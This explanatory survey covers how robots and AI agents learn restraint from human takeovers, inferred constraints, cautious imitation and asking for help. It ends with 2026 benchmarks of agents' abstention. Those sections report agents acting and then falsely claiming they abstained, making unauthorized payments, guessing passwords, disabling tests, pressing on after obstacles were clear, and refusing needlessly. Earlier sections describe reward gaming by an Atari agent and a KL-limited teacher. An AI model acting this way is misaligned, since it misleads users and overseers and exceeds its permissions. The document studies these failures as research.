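| Method | Steps controlled by the expert before the car reliably avoided collisions | Jerkiness of the final policy | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Not achieved after 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
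| Human driver | Not applicable | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

The HG-DAgger car needed the least help but weaved. Most of its data showed the expert swerving away from a wall, and it copied those recovery movements as if they were normal driving. The car trained with Expert Intervention Learning drove more smoothly, but both cars stayed much closer to obstacles than the human driver did. A likely reason is that the expert stays out when the car's driving is tolerable, even if the expert would have driven more carefully.

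### Treating a takeover as a penalty

People can often see that something is going wrong without being able to correct it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A clone of that driver would learn to brake late and hard, when it should learn to avoid the situation.

Their method therefore uses reinforcement learning. The action just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, an action taken *k* steps before the penalized one has a value of −γ^*k*, assuming no other takeovers. With γ = 0.99, an action 50 steps earlier still has a value of about −0.61, so the penalty also lowers the value of the earlier choices that led to the trouble.

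In simulation, the researchers varied the supervisor's skill at the task. The table shows the weakest supervisor for each task, with scores scaled so that a reference expert gets 100.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Two-legged walking | About 20 | 11.9 | 102.9 | 19.1 |
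| One-legged hopping | About 15 | 25.2 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

RLIF far outperformed the supervisors it learned from, but its advantage was much smaller when takeovers came at random times, so the timing helped. However, the simulated supervisor used a separate measure of quality to decide when to step in, and that measure could be much better than the supervisor's own skill at the task. Performance fell when the researchers made the measure less accurate. With a real person supervising a robot arm, RLIF reached 100 percent success at inserting a peg after about 20 minutes, and 95 percent at unfolding a cloth.

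A robot trained on the reward learns only the restraint that the supervisor enforces. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score unless the supervisor also took over when it was too slow.

### Modeling why the person stayed out

A person may stay out because the robot is doing well, because a mistake wouldn't matter much, or because stepping in is too much trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, compare a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter with one moving towards a plastic jar. People are more likely to step in to save the glass one. Their model of this choice is

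$$P(\text{step in} \mid x, a) = \Phi\Big(Q(x,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}}\big[Q(x,a')\big] - c\Big)$$

where *a* is what the person would do, *Q* is the value of an action, and π̂ is the person's expectation of what the robot will do. The constant *c* is the effort of stepping in, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard normal distribution.

Suppose *c* is 2 and the person expects the robot to hit the jar. If stepping in would improve the outcome by 4 for the glass jar, the person takes over with probability Φ(2), or about 98 percent. If it would improve the outcome by only 1 for the plastic jar, the probability is Φ(−1), or about 16 percent. So a person who stays out near the glass jar almost certainly expected the robot to miss it. Staying out near the plastic jar is much weaker evidence that they expected a miss, but Expert Intervention Learning would put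 both cases in the same group.

The robot has access to neither the values nor the person's expectations. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore train two networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's expectations, to predict when people step in and what they do. In a test with a real robot arm, the policy at first could not fit a block through a matching hole. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80 percent of the time, while other imitation methods improved little. In a study with ten people, the model also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary classifier.

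The model uses only the current situation, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. It also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. If a supervisor stays out because they trust the robot too much, the model can wrongly count that as evidence of good behavior.

### Extending a correction to situations that never happened

Like a careful expert, a prompt supervisor leaves few examples of dangerous situations. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with forecasts. Their system predicts where a car will be over the next second if it keeps doing what it is doing, and shows this path to the supervisor. If the supervisor steps in, the method assumes that their action would also be better than the car's at the next *L* forecast situations. For each forecast situation *x̃*, it adds the loss

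$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \pi(a_{\text{human}} \mid \tilde{x}) - \beta \log \pi(a_{\text{car}} \mid \tilde{x})\Big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the policy gives the person's action more probability relative to the car's. For example, if a person brakes 20 meters behind a truck, the car also learns that braking is better than continuing at 18, 16, 14 and 12 meters, without ever having been that close.

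In a driving simulator, a real person supervised the car's training and controlled 2,900 of the 10,000 steps. The trained car then completed 76 percent of its test drives. The best competing method completed 46 percent after 4,900 steps of human control. Expert Intervention Learning, which had succeeded with the model car, completed only 1 percent.

In further tests with a program as the supervisor, the success rate was 81 percent with the full method and 42 percent when the car learned only from the takeovers. It was 36 percent when the researchers copied the corrections into the forecast situations but did not mark the car's own action as worse. Most of the gain therefore depended on marking that action as worse.

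Forecasts help only over short periods. The best value of *L* was 4, or 0.4 seconds. Further ahead, the supervisor's action may no longer be right, since steering that avoids a parked car now may be too late a second from now. Cai and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation and assumed that the supervisor's corrections were always right.

### What real takeovers look like

The newest of these methods began with a study of when people step in. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms for about 200,000 steps. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same when people took over as when they didn't. People tended to step in after the robot had made no progress for a while.

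Their corrections were often poor. The researchers divided the number of steps left to the goal after an action by the number left after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the person left the robot further from the goal.

A takeover can therefore mean the robot should have acted sooner rather than held back. Suppose a robot waits for a colleague's hand to leave the table, and a supervisor who hasn't noticed the hand takes over to speed things up. RLIF would penalize the wait, and Expert Intervention Learning would label it bad.

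Q-OIL uses takeovers as suggestions about what to try. It gives a bonus to actions that people take during them, on top of a reward for completing the task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, some of this bonus would flow back to the mistakes that caused the takeover, so the robot could learn to get into trouble. To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates of value. One, *Q*_task, leaves out the bonus. The other guides the robot, and its target is

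$$r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(x', a')$$

where *r* is the task reward, *b* is the bonus during a takeover and zero otherwise, and *x′* and *a′* are the next situation and action. Because the value of the next step never includes a bonus, the actions before a takeover gain nothing from it.

The researchers compared Q-OIL with a method that combines cloning and reinforcement learning on a two-armed robot. Q-OIL succeeded in 50 percent of 30 attempts to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, and the other method never did. At pouring coffee beans into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in 70 percent of ten attempts and the other method in 30 percent. In a separate comparison with four human supervisors, RLIF failed to learn two simulated tasks in the time allowed, which is some evidence that robots learn slowly from timing alone when the supervisors are real people. All of these tests measured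 whether the robot finished its task, so they don't show whether it learned to wait when it should.

Even the researchers' model of when people step in explains only part of that behavior. On new data, it flagged 61 percent of the moments when people were intervening, but only 17.5 percent of the moments it flagged were interventions.

### Preference, inattention and excessive caution

Drivers often take over from a system that has made no mistake. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) uses a system that controls a car's speed and always keeps to the legal limit. In an earlier road study of the same system, drivers most often stepped in out of personal preference. One driver pressed the gas four times because they wanted to slow down later and more smoothly.

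The algorithm doesn't copy these takeovers directly, because people react late and then overcorrect. It extends each pedal press back in time by half its duration, up to three seconds, and averages the resulting speed with the system's own. In a simulator study with 43 people, this made drivers more satisfied and reduced how often they intervened. But if the system would pass a sign at the limit of 50 and the driver passes it at 60, the system would learn to pass it at 55, breaking a limit it used to keep. Fewer takeovers can therefore be a sign that a system has lost some restraint.

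An inattentive operator causes the opposite problem by failing to step in when they should. At ten steps a second, an operator who looks at a phone for 20 seconds lets through 200 steps that Expert Intervention Learning would label good enough. The developer could use an eye tracker, for instance, to detect when the operator wasn't watching and leave those steps out.

Supervisors can also be too strict. Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated supervisor took over, and got the best results from one between strict and lax. A strict supervisor had to drive more and prevented mistakes the clone could have learned from, while a lax one gave too little feedback. A supervisor who stops acceptable behavior also teaches the clone to avoid it needlessly, because the method labels that behavior bad. Both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger improved quickly at first but then stopped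 improving when the supervisor in a racing game judged similar situations inconsistently.

### Acts that are over before anyone can react

Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks where the expert can't quickly notice and respond to danger. Suppose a robot clearing a table knocks a glass to the floor with a movement that takes 0.2 seconds, and its supervisor needs one second to react. If the robot takes ten steps a second, the movement fills steps 1 and 2, and the supervisor takes over at step 11.

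HG-DAgger's data start at step 11, when the supervisor moves the arm away from the broken glass. No example shows anyone preventing a break, however many glasses the robot breaks. If Expert Intervention Learning marks the five steps before each takeover as bad, it labels the harmless steps 6 to 10 bad and the movement that caused the break good enough. A window of 15 steps would include that movement, but also 13 other steps.

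RLIF puts its penalty on step 10. Over many runs, it can still learn that the movement leads to a takeover and that leaving the glass alone does not. But it has to break glasses to learn this, so it can't prevent an irreversible first mistake.

The supervisor can prevent the accident only if a warning, such as the arm swinging towards the glass, comes at least one second before it. A forecast like the one Cai and colleagues display can provide that warning if the movement is predictable. Holding each action until someone approves it is more reliable. This is practical for a software agent about to delete a file, but not for a car in traffic.

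### Copying the decision to block

In an early experiment, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used this kind of approval to train a copy of the supervisor. They slowed down three Atari games so that a person could watch a learning agent and block any catastrophic action before it happened. After about four and a half hours, they trained a classifier to predict which actions the person would block, and it replaced the person. This is close to cloning restraint by itself, because the classifier learned only which actions to block, while the agent learned to play. They also set the classifier's threshold low, accepting some needless blocks to avoid missing a catastrophe.

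In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. The classifier prevented every catastrophe in both games, even with a Pong agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them. The Pong agent continued because it kept forgetting what it had learned.

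Road Runner was harder, because the character could die in many ways and the agent could score more by dying and repeating the first level. An early classifier blocked the usual way of dying on purpose, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner of the screen until the coyote caught it. The classifier had probably seen few examples like that. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's 20,000 training labels, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without any blocking, the rate was 0.005.

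The rarity of catastrophes also determined how long a person had to watch. The time needed is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where *t* is the time to judge one action, ρ is the number of actions per attempted catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and *N* was 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that careful would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early in training, which would be safe only in a simulator or with someone blocking every attempt.

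Researchers are still trying to automate the supervisor. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns when to take over from a robot, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still step in.

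## Can a clone be kept from doing what the expert never did?

An expert who never attempts an act leaves no record of it, unlike a supervisor who blocks one. If an administrator's log contains no deletion of a shared folder, the administrator may refuse to delete shared folders or may never have needed to, and a clone trained on that log can't learn which from it.

### How much an absence proves

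Suppose an expert does something with probability *p* at each opportunity. The chance that it never happens in *n* independent opportunities is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the record still allows with 95 percent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The formula is common in medicine. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact form for small trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the approximation in medical writing to 1975. After 3,000 opportunities without a deletion, the administrator's true deletion rate could still be 1 in 1,000.

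Training doesn't rule out that rate in the clone either. A clone that gives deletion a probability of 0.001 at each of the 3,000 opportunities has a total log loss only about 3 higher than one that gives it zero. If the first clone samples its actions from its predicted probabilities, it has a 63 percent chance of deleting at least one shared folder in its next 1,000 opportunities.

An opportunity counts only if the act was available and attractive. If deleting a shared folder would have helped with just 30 of the 3,000 requests, the limit rises to 9.5 percent. Opportunities must also be independent. Five minutes of driving at ten steps a second produces 3,000 steps, but perhaps only one chance to overtake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for the event. For example, a log of typed commands won't show a folder that the administrator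 deleted with the mouse.

The simplest safeguard is to block every action that is missing from the record. This is often sensible for a software agent, which can't delete anything if it has no tool for deleting. But the same rule would have banned using the rudder, which is missing from the flight-simulator log, and a clone flying in a crosswind might need it. To tell which actions the expert avoided and which the expert just didn't need, the developer has to know what the expert would have done if every action were allowed.

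### Inferring a rule from a detour

Constraint inference makes that comparison. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known goal and a map of the possible moves. They assume that the expert tends to choose better paths but doesn't always choose the best one. If the only aim is to take few steps, the probability of a path ξ is

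$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\text{length}(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{-\beta\,\text{length}(\xi')}}$$

where the sum covers every permitted path and β measures how strongly the expert prefers short ones.

Suppose an expert always walks a 10-step path around a patch of floor, although a 6-step path crosses it. If these are the only two paths and β is 1, an expert who was free to cross would take the long one with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8 percent, and would take it three times in a row with probability of about 0.000006. If a rule forbids crossing, the expert takes the long path with probability 1. Three long walks therefore favor a rule by about 170,000 to 1. Even someone who had thought only one patch in 10,000 was off limits should now put the odds of a rule at about 17 to 1.

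The strength of this conclusion depends heavily on β. If the expert cared little about distance (β = 0.1), the probability of three long walks without any rule would be 6 percent.

Scobee and Sastry's method looks for the rule that removes the largest share of the expected paths without removing any path the expert took. This is why some paths the expert never took give almost no evidence of a rule. If there were also a 20-step path that the expert never used, forbidding it would remove less than a millionth of the probability. In a simulated grid, the method found most of the hidden rules but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move would rarely have helped anyone reach the goal.

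A rule that forbids everything the expert didn't do would always fit the demonstrations best. To avoid inferring that rule, the method adds one small ban at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the bans it added forbade things that were actually allowed.

The researchers also tested the method on 16 people walking around an obstacle on a floor, which they divided into one-foot squares. They first learned how people crossed the empty floor, then used the walks around the obstacle to infer what had changed. The method detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

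### What else could explain the detour

The inference assumes that the researchers know the expert's goal and that nothing else explains the long walk. If the expert took the long path to get coffee, and the model leaves that goal out, the method will wrongly infer a rule about the floor. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that different combinations of goals and rules can produce the same behavior, which is why most methods take the goal as given.

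The expert also has to know about the shortcut. An administrator who has never heard of a faster command will never use it, just like one who considers it dangerous, and the method will infer a rule in both cases.

Exceptions cause the opposite error. Scobee and Sastry's method can't learn a rule that even one demonstration breaks, so if the expert crosses the patch once to help someone who has fallen, the method no longer bans that path. It is therefore a poor fit for restraint that has legitimate exceptions, unless the map includes whatever justifies them.

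More varied demonstrations can narrow the range of explanations. Kim, Swamy and colleagues found in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) that constraint inference tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, so they use several tasks that share the same rules. If the expert walks onto the left half of the patch to reach a power socket, that half can't be off limits. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that chooses the start and end points of new demonstrations to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the floor example, the method might have the expert walk between two points on opposite sides of the right half.

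### Constraint inference for robots

Scobee and Sastry's examples had a few dozen squares and predictable moves. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on their formulation. Many later methods follow a loop that Liu and colleagues illustrate with a grid. A learner first finds the best path to the goal with no rules. The method then bans places on that path where the expert never went. The learner finds the best path that respects the bans, and the loop repeats until its path matches the expert's.

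If the learner has to try its paths in the real world, it breaks the rules to discover them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by trying the paths in a model instead. They train the model on the expert's recordings to predict the result of each movement, then make small random changes to the expert's movements and predict where these would lead. If a changed sequence would earn more reward than the expert's, they use it as an example of forbidden behavior.

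They prove that this reasoning is sound under ideal conditions. Suppose the expert always acts as well as the rules allow, and a changed sequence, followed by the best permitted continuation, would earn more than the expert did. The sequence must then break a rule, because otherwise the expert could have followed it and done better. Counting the continuation matters because a shortcut can look good for a few steps and then reach a dead end.

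In practice, both the predictions and the estimated value of the continuation contain errors. On five simulated robots, the method still reduced rule violations by 35 to 97 percent compared with an earlier method, which had learned from four times as much additional data that could include violations. In four simulated mazes, the robot spent 4 to 9 percent of its steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 percent for the earlier method. Some of those steps were due to the steering, because a robot that had the true map still cut across forbidden areas at corners on up to 6 percent of its steps.

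An expert who isn't quite optimal can shift the inferred rule. When the researchers specified in advance that the rule was a boundary at an unknown position, the method needed only one demonstration per robot. For one robot, it inferred a boundary at −2.98, and the true position was −3. For another, it placed the same boundary at −2.05, an error the researchers link to a demonstration that met the conditions for optimal behavior less closely.

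Even perfect inference may not recover the rule the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inference instead finds all the situations from which the expert could no longer avoid breaking the rule. A driver who wants to avoid trees also avoids being close to one at high speed, so the recordings can't show which of the two is the rule.

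This causes trouble when the clone's body differs from the expert's. Suppose a car traveling at 20 meters per second can stop in 25 meters, and a truck at the same speed needs 50. From recordings of the car, the method would forbid being within 25 meters of a tree at that speed. The rule would classify a truck 30 meters from the tree as safe, even though the truck could no longer stop before hitting it. The rule would also keep a vehicle with better brakes than the car farther from the tree than necessary.

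### Asking when plausible experts disagree

Unlike constraint inference, the method in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, doesn't need a known goal. This is because the clone acts only to the extent that its plausible models of the expert agree on what the expert would do, and otherwise asks the expert.

The researchers define "plausible" precisely. The clone starts with a list of possible expert policies and a prior weight for each, then updates the weights with every action it sees the expert take. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. If Π_α is the set it keeps, the clone's own probability of taking action *a* after history *h*, and its probability of asking, are

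$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi_\alpha} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \hat{\pi}(a \mid h)$$

The refund example shows why this helps with restraint. A policy that declines photographs and one that declines altered receipts fit the record equally well. When the first altered PDF arrives, one policy is certain to pay and the other to decline. The lowest probability that either policy gives each action is therefore zero, so the clone is certain to ask, whereas an ordinary clone would have to guess.

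Asking becomes rarer because each answer counts against the policies that predicted it badly. Take the earlier case of two policies that delete a file with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, and suppose they start with equal weight. Each time the expert answers "wait", the weight of the second policy grows by a factor of 1.4 relative to the first. After 14 such answers, the first has less than 1 percent of the total weight. If α is 0.01, the clone then drops it and stops asking about such files. Over the clone's whole life, the expected sum of θ³ is at most

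$$s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions and *w* is the prior weight of the expert's true policy. A sum with a fixed limit can't contain endless steps on which the clone is, say, 10 percent likely to ask.

### What the theorem guarantees

The expert's true policy stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, which is 99 percent when *w* is 0.1 and α is 0.001. While it stays there, the clone never gives an action a higher probability than the expert would. So the clone won't delete a shared folder if the expert never would, even if the record contains few chances to delete one.

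The guarantee is weaker for acts that the expert does rarely. When the clone asks, the expert might take the rare action, and this adds to the clone's own chance of taking it. At each step, the total probability can be up to 1 + θ times what it would have been with the expert in charge. These factors multiply over time, so the proof depends on questions becoming rare. If an event has probability *p* over *t* steps with the expert acting throughout, the chance that it happens with the clone, while the true policy stays in the plausible set, is at most

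$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

This limit approaches zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, 1,000 steps and the same values of α and *w*, it falls below 1 percent only when *p* is below about e^(−3,700,000). In practice, the formula gives a useful limit for acts the expert would never do, but a very weak one for acts the expert would do once in a million times. The real clone may stay far below the limit, as it did in the travel-agency simulation, where it had about half a million possible experts to choose among.

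The proof assumes that the expert's true policy is on the clone's list and that neither the expert nor the environment reacts differently depending on who chose an action. A customer who is ruder to software than to people would break the second assumption. The developer must also set α well below *w* without knowing *w*, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate *w*. A smaller α makes the clone safer but keeps more policies in the set, so the clone asks the expert more often.

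### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers of language models often use a simpler safeguard. After cloning, they train the model further with rewards and penalize it for moving away from the clone. The penalty is usually the KL divergence used in on-policy distillation, with the clone in place of the teacher. The idea is that because the clone imitates people, a model that stays close to it won't do what people would refuse to do.

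Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why limiting a new policy's KL divergence from the clone can fail. Suppose the expert would never delete a shared folder, but the clone gives deletion a probability of 0.001 because the record of the expert's behavior can't rule it out. A policy that always deletes the folder has a KL divergence of log(1/0.001), or about 6.9, from the clone, but an infinite divergence from the expert. If the total limit is 10, the policy can be certain to do something that the clone would do as rarely as 1 time in 22,000.

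Unfamiliar situations make the problem worse. An ideal imitator might consider every policy a computer program could describe and give more weight to shorter programs. One of these policies copies the expert until a new kind of event happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. Until that event, it fits the record exactly as well as the expert's own policy. If its program is 20 bits longer than the expert's, it must get at least about a millionth as much weight as the expert's policy. Switching to it after the event therefore uses at most about 20 bits of the KL budget (roughly 14 in the units above).

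This limit doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. With more data, the simplest event that has not yet happened can only become more complex, but the researchers prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound.

To look for the effect in a real model, the researchers had the language model Mixtral play both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with a reward for positive feeling in the student's replies and limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, and staying silent after that added almost none. Another language model preferred the original teacher in 89 percent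 of comparisons with the teacher trained under the limit of 20, and in 85 percent with the one trained under the limit of 10.

The teacher had in effect learned to stay silent when it didn't need to, and no human teacher in its training data is likely to have done so as consistently. The experiment doesn't test the whole theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator, and the experiment can't confirm the theory's claim that the policies with the highest rewards tend to be simple. But it shows that reward training can turn a simple behavior that was rare in the imitator into a habit. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often. A developer who tracks only the average divergence per word could therefore miss the problem.

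The researchers propose measuring divergence from the cautious clone in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* instead. That clone never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does, provided the true policy is in its plausible set, so a policy with a divergence of at most 10 from the clone also has a divergence of at most 10 from the expert. Any policy with a finite divergence from the clone therefore can't do something the expert would never do. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a clone at the scale of a language model. The researchers suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, since the whole group might miss the same possibility.

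Even a policy kept close to the expert's true policy can make the expert's rare mistakes much more often. If a tired administrator deletes the wrong folder once in 1,000 opportunities, a policy trained with rewards could do it every time with a KL divergence from the administrator's policy of about 6.9 nats per opportunity.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An agent can also decide when to ask for help without keeping a list of possible experts. Plaut and colleagues' agents ask a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. Their method is related to ThriftyDAgger's novelty test, but it comes with a proof.

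In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the proof rests on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action *a* in situation *x*, and let π_m be the mentor's policy. For any two situations *x* and *x′*, the assumption is

$$\left|\,\mu(x, \pi_m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi_m(x'))\,\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

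where *L* is a constant. If *L* is 0.02 and the two situations are 0.5 apart, using the mentor's answer from one in the other changes the risk of catastrophe by at most 1 percentage point.

The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose that same action. If that situation isn't similar enough, the agent asks the mentor. To delete a folder without asking, the agent therefore needs an example of the mentor deleting a similar one, and examples of the mentor doing other things don't count, however many there are. When an act is missing from the record, the agent asks about it, so it doesn't have to decide whether a rule explains the absence.

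Whether the agent asks before paying depends largely on how it measures similarity. An altered PDF receipt may differ from a genuine one by a single digit. If the agent compares the images pixel by pixel, it will find them nearly identical and pay without asking. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer rises sharply once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimeters. They answer that a good description of the situation would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it must recognize when a situation is unfamiliar in the way that matters, which is the main difficulty with altered receipts.

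The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of features that describe a situation. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the limit on questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features. Ignoring constants, the limit over 10,000 steps would be about 1,000 questions with one feature and about 6,600 with ten. A mentor might therefore not save much time for years.

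An agent that learns this way aims to do about as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which the agent can eventually do as well as possible even if the mentor doesn't. The mentor only has to avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then treat actions the mentor never takes as potentially dangerous without copying how often the mentor takes the others. The result holds only if there are a limited number of situations and possible environments, so that the agent could in time ask about every situation it might meet.

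## How well do current AI agents know when not to act?

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 AI models on 60 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair make the same request, but in one of them the researchers had changed the data, the tools or the rules to make it impossible. A model got a pair right if it completed the possible task and declined the impossible one. The best model got 70 percent of the pairs right with basic supporting software and 80 percent with an improved version.

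The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and tools, and controls when it stops. The researchers began with a basic harness, which a coding agent then revised over several rounds in response to the failures of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. One revision made the tested agent check whether missing evidence was a reason to stop or something it could still find. The table shows some of the results.

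| Model | Correctly declined, basic harness | Both tasks right, basic harness | Correctly declined, revised harness | Both tasks right, revised harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 70.0% | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.3% | 66.7% | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% | 38.3% | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3% | 48.3% | 78.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 35.0% | 70.0% | 48.3% |
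| Mistral Large 3 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 5.0% |

The models were the same in both setups, so they were already capable of some of the restraint they lacked with the basic harness. A low score therefore doesn't prove that training failed to teach the ability.

An agent can also get a low pair score by failing possible tasks. With the basic harness, Claude Opus 5 correctly declined 36 of the 60 impossible tasks but got only 23 pairs right. In the other 13 of those 36 pairs, it failed the possible task, either by refusing needlessly or by making an ordinary mistake. The test may also favor OpenAI's models, because its possible tasks were limited to those GPT-5.6 Sol could complete.

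### How agents fail in AgentAbstain

AgentAbstain, from July 2026, covers 17 older models but shows more fully how agents fail. Its matched pairs run in 42 simulated environments and include eight reasons to abstain. An agent can notice five of them before it starts: a missing detail, an ambiguous request, conflicting requirements, high stakes, or the lack of a suitable tool. The other three come up during the work, when a tool fails, two sources disagree, or a new risk appears.

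Besides the software check for forbidden changes, another language model judges whether the agent refused or asked a question when it should have.

On average, the models passed 80.6 percent of the tasks where acting was right and 59.1 percent of those where abstaining was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most pairs right, at 59.5 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. Gemini passed 90.5 percent of the tasks that called for acting and 65.4 percent of those that called for abstaining. Claude passed 76.5 and 79.0 percent, respectively, and was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

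Skill at a task hardly predicted restraint. Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between each model's success on the two halves of a pair, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it averaged −0.10. If success on the two halves were unrelated, the average scores imply that models would succeed on both in about 47.6 percent of pairs (0.806 × 0.591). The actual mean was 45.7 percent. Newer models were not always more restrained. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models gained 13 and 22 points on abstaining, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

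The models abstained most reliably when they had no suitable tool and least reliably when sources disagreed. They were no better at abstaining when a mistake would change something, doing so correctly on 58.5 percent of those tasks, compared with 61.8 percent of tasks that asked only for information.

In 19.7 percent of the runs where abstaining was right, the agent went ahead anyway. In another 17.8 percent it took no forbidden action but didn't refuse or ask either, so the user got no warning. The most worrying failures were the 2.6 percent (115 runs) in which the agent acted and then said it had abstained, because a user who believes that message has no reason to look for the damage. GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of its runs on tasks that involved changing something.

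Agents also acted before noticing a problem or after mentioning it. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized payments of $500 after acknowledging that they lacked the tool to verify them. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

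In tasks where the problem came up during the work, 74 percent of failures happened after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output, so more information alone would not have prevented most of these failures.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

Coding agents show the same gap between noticing and stopping. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 software repairs that an agent could normally make and added obstacles. In one case, the agent lacks permission to write to the folder that contains the bug. By about the eighth step, it has usually seen its edit fail, checked who owns the folder and failed to change the permissions, which is enough evidence that only a person can help.

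In tasks with a lasting obstacle, agents collected enough evidence to stop in 98.6 percent of runs. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34 percent of runs continued until they reached the 80-step limit. Some agents made unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords or disabling the tests they were supposed to pass. GPT-5.6 Sol made at least one unsafe request in 4.1 percent of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 18 percent. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

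The agents could already end a run by reporting that their work was unverified. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7 percent. Among runs with enough evidence, the share with a later unsafe request fell from 3.9 to 0.7 percent. The smaller Qwen3-Coder model used the new tool in only 20 percent of runs.

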